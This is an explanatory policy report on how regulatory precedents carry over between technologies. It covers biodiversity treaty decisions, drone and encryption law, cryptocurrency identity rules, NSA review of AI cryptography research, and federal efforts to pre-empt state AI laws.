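The 2010 paragraph on geoengineering is plainly based on the 2008 one on ocean fertilisation. It says that activities must wait "in line and consistent with decision IX/16 C", which is the 2008 decision, according to the text quoted in an ETC Group briefing. Both texts require "an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities", and both allow small studies only if researchers need "to gather specific scientific data" and have assessed the likely impact beforehand. The 2008 text limited exempt studies to coastal waters, while the 2010 text required "a controlled setting" and dropped an explicit ban on selling carbon offsets from research.

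This meets the standard for copying, and the geoengineering paragraph would probably have looked quite different without the earlier text. But ocean fertilisation is a kind of geoengineering, so the rule spread between related technologies. The members who wrote the 2008 decision had looked outside biology, to scientists advising the London Convention, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, who had said in 2007 that large-scale fertilisation was not justified. The sterile-seed decision of 2000 also called for a halt until there were better data, but nothing in the later wording suggests it was a source.

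The 2018 gene drive decision drew on different sources from the geoengineering decisions. In 2014 the convention's members urged governments to be cautious about synthetic biology, a loose term for the design and redesign of living things, and in 2016 they noted that this could also apply to gene drives. The 2018 condition on "scientifically sound case-by-case risk assessments" uses the language of the Cartagena Protocol's annex on assessing modified organisms, and the condition on consent draws on the convention's work with indigenous peoples. Unlike the geoengineering decisions, the 2018 text does not require anyone to wait for a global control system.

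The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2024), a decision adopted in Cali, Colombia, opens by citing the 2018 gene drive decision, several from 2022 and one made under the Cartagena Protocol in 2014. It cites no geoengineering decision there. All these texts mention precaution, but that could have come from the Rio Declaration of 1992, which governments adopted at the summit where the biodiversity treaty opened for signature, so this overlap is poor evidence that one decision led to another.

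### The consent rule in the Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol is a separate treaty that binds the countries that have joined it. Its main procedure is advance informed agreement. Before the first shipment of a modified organism intended for release, such as seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country in writing and supply information about the risks. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. Within 270 days of receiving it, the country must approve the shipment, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. It may refuse even if the evidence of harm is uncertain, and its silence doesn't count as agreement. Grain for food, animal feed or processing goes through a simpler procedure.

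The drafters very likely took much of this from the Basel Convention of 1989, which governs trade in hazardous waste. Under Basel, an exporting state "shall notify, or shall require the generator or exporter to notify, in writing", and under the protocol it "shall notify, or require the exporter to ensure notification to, in writing". Both treaties regulate "transboundary movement" and require written consent before a shipment can proceed. The UN Environment Programme sponsored both sets of negotiations.

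The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on dangerous chemicals and pesticides, is a less likely model. It also gives importing countries a say, but each country does this by filing a standing answer for every chemical on a shared list. Governments were negotiating it at the same time as the protocol, and versions of its procedure had existed as voluntary codes since the 1980s. The convention used the term "prior informed consent", while the biodiversity treaty of 1992 had already used "advance informed agreement" when it required members to consider a protocol. The different name may have suited exporters who didn't want modified seed to be associated with toxic waste.

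The protocol's consent rule is one of the better examples of borrowing between unrelated fields, since hazardous waste and modified organisms have no technology in common. But the negotiators might have arrived at a similar rule, worded differently, without Basel. Many developing countries wanted to be able to refuse modified organisms, and letting the importer decide is an obvious way to do that.

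The borrowed tool's origins in the waste trade also make it a poor fit for gene drives. Waste and seed move only when somebody ships them, but a mosquito carrying a gene drive can fly across a border with no exporter to give notice and no consignment to refuse. The protocol requires a government to warn its neighbours if it learns of a release that may spread to them and do significant harm, but they cannot veto the release.

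### The votes of 2025 and 2026

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, held its congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025. Members adopted a policy on synthetic biology that calls for judging each use on its own and neither endorses nor rejects the technology in general. They narrowly rejected a motion for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. Neither vote could bind a government. An early draft of another motion for the congress, *Developing a policy on geoengineering*, urged all governments to adhere to the biodiversity convention's decisions.

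The biodiversity convention's members were more divided. At their 2024 meeting, they had adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The *Outcome Statement* (2024) of the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports such research, called the guidance a turning point. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026), it was still unclear which applications counted as synthetic biology when the group met in May 2026.

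In August 2026 the scientific advisory body of the Convention on Biological Diversity sent its members a draft decision with many passages in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed. *Synthetic biology* (2026) left open whether the members would "remind" or "urge" governments to be cautious, and whether to add a "science-based approach" to the precautionary one. One version of a paragraph would have set up a new expert group, and the alternative declared such a group unnecessary. A footnote listed IUCN's new policy, adopted by vote within the previous year, among the documents that governments could take into account.

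The convention's conference in Yerevan, Armenia, ended on 31 October 2026 with nearly 50 decisions. The Convention on Biological Diversity's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists one on synthetic biology and one on assessing the risks of modified organisms, but gives no details. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported that most of the argument at the conference was about money.

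### Self-spreading vaccines and mirror life

Self-spreading vaccines are a natural place to look for signs that the gene drive decision is working as a precedent for other technologies. These are viruses engineered to spread between wild animals and immunise them, for example against a disease that rats give to people. Like gene drives, they keep spreading after their makers have lost control of them. An expert group that the convention set up in 2022 assessed the two technologies side by side, as Sirinathsinghji and Lim reported in *COP16* (2024) for the Third World Network, a campaign group. The assessment put the vaccines on an international agenda, but no government is known to have applied the gene drive conditions to them.

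The case for an influence on mirror life is even weaker. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that people, animals and plants might have little immunity to such an organism, and that it might have few natural predators. They argued that nobody should create one unless strong new evidence showed it was safe.

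Scientists worried about mirror life want to prevent anyone from making it. Gene drive rules are a poor model for this, because governments let scientists build gene drives in the laboratory and set conditions on their release. The more common comparison is with Asilomar and the voluntary pause that came before it. The existing Cartagena Protocol might cover a mirror bacterium if lawyers agreed that it was a living organism with a new combination of genetic material, but the protocol is mainly about trade and would not stop anyone from building one.

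### Precedent or a common forum

The convention's mandate explains much of this history without appeal to precedent. Its members have promised to protect all living nature, so they can take up almost any technology that might affect it. They have a standing scientific body, a secretariat and regular meetings, which some campaign groups, including the ETC Group, have attended for decades.

The debate over geoengineering in another forum shows why the forum matters. The biodiversity convention called for a halt to geoengineering in 2010. Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly for a far milder step in 2019 and again in 2024, proposing that experts study the technology, but it withdrew the proposal both times. The United States and Saudi Arabia were the main opponents in 2019. The United States has a seat in the assembly but no vote in the biodiversity convention.

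But a common forum does not explain why the decisions differ. At the 2008 meeting that called for a halt to ocean fertilisation, campaigners also wanted a halt to genetically modified trees, but got only a call for precaution. Ten years later they could cite the decisions on sterile seeds, ocean fertilisation and geoengineering when they asked for a moratorium on gene drives, and they failed again. If the earlier halts had much force as political precedents, a moratorium on gene drives should have been one of the easier ones to win.

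The 2024 meeting in Cali fits even less well with a general trend towards restriction. Members strengthened their language on geoengineering but did not explicitly continue the regular monitoring of new developments in synthetic biology that they had set up two years before. Sirinathsinghji and Lim called the synthetic biology decision "disappointingly hollow". In *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), staff of BASF, a chemical company that also sells seeds, see a broader shift in the convention from controlling risks towards promoting benefits.

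The forum probably determines which technologies governments discuss, while the interests at stake in each technology determine how far they go in regulating it. Governments reuse wording from earlier decisions when the subjects are close, as they did with ocean fertilisation and geoengineering. When the technologies are unrelated, the institution still carries over, with its expert groups and its practice of looking for new subjects. For example, one bracketed option in the August 2026 draft would have had the next expert group study artificial intelligence and its use in biology.

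## Have rules for drones, encryption and cryptocurrency been carried over to other technologies?

Members of the biodiversity treaty could take up one technology after another because they kept meeting in the same forum. Drones, encryption and cryptocurrency have no such forum. In the United States they come under an aviation agency, the export-control offices and the financial regulators, so only a court, a legislature or an official could apply their rules to another technology.

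### The main drone rules

In 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued Part 107, its basic rule for commercial flights by small drones (under 55 pounds). The pilot must be at least 16, pass a written test, keep the drone in sight and normally stay below 400 feet. People who fly for fun take a free online safety test instead, and must register any drone heavier than 250 grams.

Registered drones generally also need remote identification, a radio signal that broadcasts the drone's identity, its position and its controller's location. The FAA began enforcing this requirement in March 2024. It calls the system a digital licence plate, an idea it borrowed from cars.

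For years, companies that wanted to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, to deliver parcels or inspect power lines, had to apply for individual waivers. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for such flights at low altitude by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds. It would make the operating company, more than any individual pilot, responsible for safety.

Most drone regulation is ordinary aviation law on a smaller scale, and little of it could apply to a machine that doesn't fly. Drones usually carry cameras and usually come from China, and rules about those two features are more likely to spread to other technologies.

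### Did drones change privacy law?

In *The Drone as Privacy Catalyst* (2011), the legal scholar Ryan Calo predicted that drones could shock Americans into modernising privacy law. A drone hovering outside a window, he argued, is easier to picture than the harm done by a database. He cited the example of 1890, when the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, alarmed by portable cameras and gossip newspapers, wrote the article that launched the American law of privacy.

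Calo was right that drones would provoke legislation. In 2013 Virginia imposed a two-year moratorium on most police use of drones, and Florida, Idaho and several other states required police to get a warrant before using one. At least 18 states eventually required a warrant.

But most of these laws applied only to drones. Florida's law restricts police use of unmanned aircraft to gather evidence. In a 1989 Florida case, the US Supreme Court had ruled that officers needed no warrant to look into a man's greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet. A Florida officer may therefore need a warrant to photograph a garden with a drone but not from a helicopter. California came closer to Calo's prediction in 2015, when it extended its invasion of privacy law to people who enter the airspace above someone's land to record them, whatever device they use.

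Laws on ground robots have been similarly narrow. Interconnects' *The Collingridge Dilemma and Current Policy on Robots* describes state rules for delivery robots that assumed the machines would have wheels, and so did not cover Boston Dynamics' legged robot, Spot. When a legislature defines a technology by its design, it limits how far the rule can extend to other technologies.

Drones had little to do with broader privacy law. California passed the first comprehensive state law on consumer data in 2018, under pressure from a ballot initiative and after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. About 20 states now have similar laws, which concern companies that collect personal data.

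In the courts, a precedent about phones restricted surveillance from the air, the reverse of the influence Calo expected. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's locations. Three years later, a federal appeals court relied on that decision when it ruled against Baltimore's use of camera planes to track people's movements across the city.

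Some drone laws and other privacy laws may also have had the same cause. In 2013 Montana restricted police drones and, in the same session, became the first state to require a warrant for phone location data. Its legislators were evidently worried about surveillance in general.

### Restrictions on Chinese-made technology

The dates mostly suggest that American restrictions on Chinese telecommunications equipment were the model for later measures against Chinese cars, internet routers and AI, although those measures also resemble the restrictions on Chinese drones. In 2012 a congressional committee warned American companies against buying network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers, and in August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying it. Congress first imposed such a restriction on drones in December 2019, when it barred the Defense Department from buying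 Chinese ones. But the US Army had already stopped using drones made by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, in 2017, so the military's concern about drones was partly independent of the telecommunications measures.

The United States later restricted foreign drones through a list created for telecoms equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) started its "Covered List" of equipment that it considers a threat to national security in 2021, with products from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. New models of listed equipment can't get the approval they need for sale in the United States. In December 2024 Congress ordered the FCC to add DJI and another Chinese drone maker within a year unless a security agency cleared them. No agency did, and in December 2025 the FCC went further and listed new drones made in any foreign country, except those that the Defense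 or Homeland Security departments approve.

In one case, regulators turned to cars before drones. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule banning Chinese and Russian software from the systems that connect cars to the outside world. It adopted the ban in January 2025, starting with the 2027 model year, under a 2019 executive order on the supply chain for communications technology. That month, it also asked for comments on using the same authority against Chinese drones, a plan it later dropped.

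Routers are the best evidence that the drone restrictions served as a model for other technologies. In March 2026 the FCC added new foreign-made consumer routers to the Covered List, copying the design of the drone entry from three months before. Earlier entries had mostly named companies, but these two each covered a whole type of product based on where it was made and let the same two departments grant exemptions. The FCC might have restricted routers even without the drone entry, since officials had worried for years about Chinese hackers breaking into routers, which are themselves communications equipment.

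The AI measures draw more on rules for social media. In February 2025 members of Congress introduced a bill to ban the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices. Its title and main provision followed those of a 2022 law that banned TikTok from such devices. Rivalry with China would probably have led to restrictions on most of these products whichever came first, but the first legal tools came from telecoms regulation.

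### Computer code as speech

The best-known legal argument in this history came from a challenge to US controls on encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence because the export rules classed encryption as a munition. He sued in 1995.

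A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, by two votes to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely to one another, so publishing it is a form of speech. A rule that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. The panel struck down the export rules as they applied to source code because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate review by a court. It did not hold that the Constitution protects all software.

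*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* has less legal force than its reputation suggests, because the court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. But other courts accepted the idea that code can be speech. In April 2000 an appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code, without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. In 2001 an appeals court in New York agreed, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the government may regulate what a program does even if its code is also speech.

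The same argument arose over guns in 2013, after a Texan company, Defense Distributed, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. The State Department demanded their removal under the same arms-export rules that it applied to Bernstein. The company sued, and its complaint cited a 1978 Justice Department opinion that those rules were unconstitutional when they stopped scientists from publishing ideas about cryptography. The link between the two technologies is therefore explicit, though the company's lawyers made it.

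The argument didn't win in court. In 2015 Robert Pitman, a federal trial judge in Texas, accepted that the files had some protection as speech but refused to suspend the rules. An appeals court upheld his decision in 2016 because it thought the risk to national security outweighed the temporary harm to the company. It did not decide the speech question. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, but a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement because officials had not followed the proper procedure. In 2026 an appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge to a New Jersey law against distributing such files. It held that code is not protected speech merely because it is code, and that the company had not explained what its files expressed.

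Tornado Cash raised the same issue for cryptocurrency. It is a mixer, a set of programs that pools people's deposits so that outsiders can't tell which withdrawal belongs to whom. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Some users sued, partly on free-speech grounds, and Judge Pitman ruled against them in 2023. In November 2024 the appeals court reversed him for a reason unrelated to speech. Sanctions law lets the Treasury block property, and the court held that programs that run by themselves and that nobody can alter or control are not property.

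Roman Storm, one of the mixer's developers, also raised the speech argument when prosecutors charged him. The judge rejected it in 2024, reasoning, much as the New York court had about DVDs, that the Constitution doesn't protect what code does. In 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges.

Bernstein's case may have had more effect outside the courtroom. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had backed Bernstein, also represented Matthew Green, a computer science professor who wanted to republish the Tornado Cash code for teaching. The foundation cited Bernstein's case when it publicly pressed the Treasury to protect publication. In September 2022 the Treasury stated that Americans could copy the code, publish it and teach with it, though it may have intended to allow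 this all along.

Opponents of restrictions on AI model weights now make the same argument. Weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. In 2024 the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that there is no general First Amendment right to publish them. He reasoned that Bernstein's source code conveyed an idea from one person to another, whereas nobody reads a list of weights to learn what its author thinks. Opponents of restrictions reply that researchers do study published weights, and share them partly to let others check their work. Court rulings so far somewhat favour Rozenshtein's side, because they protect what code expresses but let governments regulate what it does.

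Encryption also offers a lesson for controlling AI model weights, which are as easy to copy as any other file. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. He found that governments have far more trouble controlling information than physical assets, and advised caution about governing AI the way encryption was governed.

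### Reviewing cryptography research in 1981 and 2026

The US government has also tried to control cryptography research before publication. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was almost alone in the field until university researchers made major advances in the 1970s. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing in a personal capacity, warned the organisers of a conference that its papers might break the arms-export law. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. In 1978 the government ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret, then lifted the order after protests.

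*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how officials and academics then looked for a compromise. A study group of nine, including Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer, rejected compulsory review and recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return the papers promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the result.

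By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers under this procedure. It objected to two, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* nonetheless declared that the system had failed. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) was more positive, reporting that the procedure was still running, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm.

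Both sides had worried about precedent in 1981, for opposite reasons. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA feared that a voluntary system would set a precedent, and that a "blockbuster" paper might one day slip through it. According to the council, Davida's fear had not come true 15 years later.

Nuclear law offered a stricter model. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen with no government funding. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined cryptography in the same report as secret patents and atomic energy data. Officials and legislators could easily have compared the two fields, but Congress did not extend the nuclear rule to cryptography.

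The question came up again in July 2026, when Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

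By December the government wanted more caution. On the 3rd, the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also wrote that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause, but said it was unclear whether all of them had done so. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

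Anthropic and OpenAI responded on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for resisting quantum computers. The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, but they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

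*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. The 1981 system applied only to disclosure, since researchers could study whatever they liked and the NSA saw only their finished papers. The reported 2026 request applied to discovery itself, because it asked companies to stop work before they had results. The 1981 system also had a published procedure and a route of appeal, whereas the public learned of the 2026 request only through leaks.

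There is no evidence that officials modelled the 2026 request on the 1981 review. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) instead compares the request with the Clipper chip of 1993, as a warning against new controls. The chip was an encryption device for telephones, and the government would have held spare keys to it. Almost everyone who sent written comments on the resulting standard opposed it, a researcher found a serious flaw in the system, and the Clinton administration eventually abandoned it. A simpler explanation than precedent for the likeness between 1981 and 2026 is that the same agency was doing the same job.

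Wallerstein doubted that voluntary review would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of which caused trouble, and it had an agency that understood the subject. Frontier AI research is similar in that a few companies do most of it, and VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency able to test the top models properly. But the number of troublesome results may be much larger in AI.

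The NSA's role may already be expanding from cryptography to AI. VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. According to Castro, the NSA is also considering whether to push for security clearances for some cryptography research, limits on commercial use of AI in this area, and early access to important findings. If the government adopts such rules, they will set a much firmer precedent than a private request.

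### Identity checks, from banks to cloud computing

Cryptocurrency exchanges inherited the duty to identify their customers from banks. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made American banks keep records that could help investigators, and the Patriot Act of 2001 led to rules that have required banks to have a written customer identification programme since 2003. A bank must collect each new customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number, and check them against documents or other records. Money transmitters, such as companies that wire cash abroad, have their own duties to verify customers and report suspicious transactions. The Treasury applied the transmitters' rules to crypto exchanges in 2013.

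In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed similar rules for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. They would have to identify their foreign customers by collecting details such as names, addresses, payment methods and internet addresses. They would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal followed two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to disguise their attacks. The second, from October 2023, added the requirement to report AI training.

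The proposal's wording appears to come from banking law. Each cloud company would need a "Customer Identification Program", the term used in the 2003 bank rules. It would also have to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of a corporate customer, the same threshold the Treasury uses when companies open bank accounts. In October 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed "know your customer" checks for providers of computing power, explicitly using the financial industry as their model.

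Crypto seems to have contributed little to the Commerce Department's proposed cloud rules. The department would have had the same hackers to worry about and the same bank rules to copy even if crypto exchanges had never existed. Both crypto and cloud regulation would probably have looked quite different without those bank rules. Crypto exchanges did show that an online business could check the identities of customers around the world, but online banks and brokers had already shown that. The department had not finalized its proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order.

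### Securities law

Securities law, which covers investments such as shares and bonds, has a similar history. In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled on a Florida company, Howey, that sold strips of orange grove to visitors and offered to tend the trees and share the profits. The court held that the buyers had really bought an investment, so the company should have registered the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the resulting test, a scheme is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

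In 2017 the SEC applied the *Howey* test to tokens sold by a crypto investment fund called the DAO. It concluded that the tokens were securities because buyers had paid for them in cryptocurrency and hoped to profit from projects that other people would select and manage. Judges have disagreed about how the test applies to other token sales. In July 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that the company Ripple had sold securities when it sold tokens directly to institutions, but not when it sold them anonymously on exchanges. Later that month another judge at the same court rejected that distinction.

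The old test also influenced how companies designed the new technology. In 2018 a senior SEC official said that a token might stop being a security once its network was so decentralised that buyers no longer relied on any particular group's efforts. This gave companies a legal reason to spread control of their networks, or at least to appear to. This fits Crootof and Ard's idea of analogical entrenchment, in which a technology develops to suit the category officials have put it in.

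The SEC has not needed precedents from crypto to regulate AI. In March 2024 it used long-standing rules against misleading clients to penalise two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI. Congress did not treat the SEC's approach to crypto as settled, either. In 2025, after the crypto industry had become one of the largest spenders in American elections, Congress passed a law that took most stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value, out of the definition of a security. The same law put stablecoin issuers under the Bank Secrecy Act, including its requirement to identify customers.

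## Do decisions not to regulate also become precedents?

In 2025 Congress took most stablecoins out of the definition of a security, so that the securities regulator would not regulate them. Supporters of light regulation also cite such decisions as precedents, and their most ambitious attempt to build on them concerned AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. That month Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that Congress had used such moratoriums before. His two examples were the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004.

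### Two temporary limits that lasted

The tax act stopped states and local governments from introducing taxes on internet access. It also stopped them from taxing the same online sale twice, or taxing online sales in ways that they didn't tax comparable sales elsewhere. They could still charge ordinary sales tax on goods bought online, and states that already taxed internet access could continue to do so. The ban was supposed to last three years. Congress extended it in 2001, let it lapse for about a year, renewed it in 2004 and 2007, and made it permanent in 2016. The exception for older access taxes ended in 2020.

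Companies were planning to sell short trips to space. For eight years, the space act barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing rules to protect the people on board unless a design or practice had already seriously hurt someone or come close to it. The agency kept its power to protect people on the ground, and companies had to warn passengers of the risks in writing. The industry calls this restriction the learning period. Congress has extended it repeatedly, and in 2024 moved its end to January 2028, when it will have lasted 23 years.

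The House bill of 2025 went much further than either. It would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with exceptions for criminal penalties, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), the consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that a later Senate version would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) to rules for self-driving cars.

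The proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws differed from the earlier limits on internet taxes and space tourism rules. A state that can't tax internet access can tax something else, and space tourists have read about the danger and agreed to it. The AI ban would have suspended rules meant for people who had not agreed to the risk, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's screening software. It also came later in the technology's life. Thierer told Congress that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months, which he considered a reason to hurry, but some states already had AI laws that they would have had to stop enforcing.

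The bill also differed from Thierer's plan. A month earlier, Thierer (2025) had suggested limiting new mandates from both federal and state authorities in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. That would have been closer to the spaceflight law, from which he took the term "learning period". The House bill left the federal government free to regulate, and suspended existing state laws as well as new ones.

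### From the budget bill to December 2026

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, objected to the moratorium, and the two agreed to shorten it to five years and add exceptions, including one for children's safety. Blackburn abandoned the deal within days. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes pre-emption. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) calls the vote a clear rejection. But the margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to strike the provision after the deal collapsed.

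Republican leaders tried again in November, when they considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill and circulated new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). The defence bill passed without pre-emption. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The administration also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White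 House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

None of this overrode state law by itself, since a president cannot repeal state statutes. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement saying that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission had no authority to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

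Colorado had already weakened its act by then. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the act, and in May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The federal campaign may have contributed, but Polis had doubted the original act since he signed it in 2024, and he had endorsed a federal moratorium a year before he signed the replacement.

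Members of Congress meanwhile moved towards pre-empting state laws in exchange for federal rules. By January 2026 Blackburn had proposed a bill that would turn the executive order into law, pre-empt certain state AI laws and create a broad federal framework, according to National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on how companies develop models, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data, but kept laws on how people use them. The pre-emption would have expired after three years to force Congress to revisit the subject, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of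 advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

After seven weeks of comments, the two sponsors narrowed the pre-emption further, according to a release posted by Capitol Releases. On 23 July they introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act, which would create "a uniform national standard" for reporting and auditing catastrophic risks (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The House sent the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI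 safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

In early December 2026, still no federal statute overrode state AI laws in general, and Democrats were about to take control of the House. In November, Trahan had proposed making the FRONTIER Act's standard a minimum, which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. The 2025 moratorium would have done nearly the reverse, suspending strict state laws without replacing them.

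### What the earlier moratoriums contributed

The two old laws gave supporters of the AI moratorium a name, an argument and the idea of a time limit. Thierer was only a witness, but Cruz, who was in a position to write law, also looked to the 1990s. At a hearing in May 2025 he said he would model an AI bill on the way Congress and President Clinton had treated the early internet. This meets the standard for citation, but the precedent probably did not prompt the proposal, because technology companies' dislike of 50 different sets of rules and Republicans' fear of losing to China were reason enough for a moratorium. The ten-year term matches neither law and may simply reflect the period over which Congress estimates the effects of a budget bill.

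Congress's earlier restraint in regulating social media probably mattered more to the outcome. When Blackburn abandoned the compromise she had just negotiated, she said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's online safety and privacy. Congress had debated both subjects for years without passing the laws she wanted. She treated that history as a warning and gave it as her reason for dropping the deal. She may have had other motives, including protecting Tennessee's musicians from AI imitations of their voices. But this is better evidence of influence than anything on the other side, because her change of mind led directly to the vote.

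### The Coordinated Framework

The 1980s decision not to write a special law for biotechnology lasted without a moratorium. In June 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. The Food and Drug Administration would oversee engineered foods and drugs, the Department of Agriculture plants and animals, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and many microbes. Officials were supposed to judge a product and its use, regardless of how it was made. The government updated the framework in 1992 and 2017 but never replaced it.

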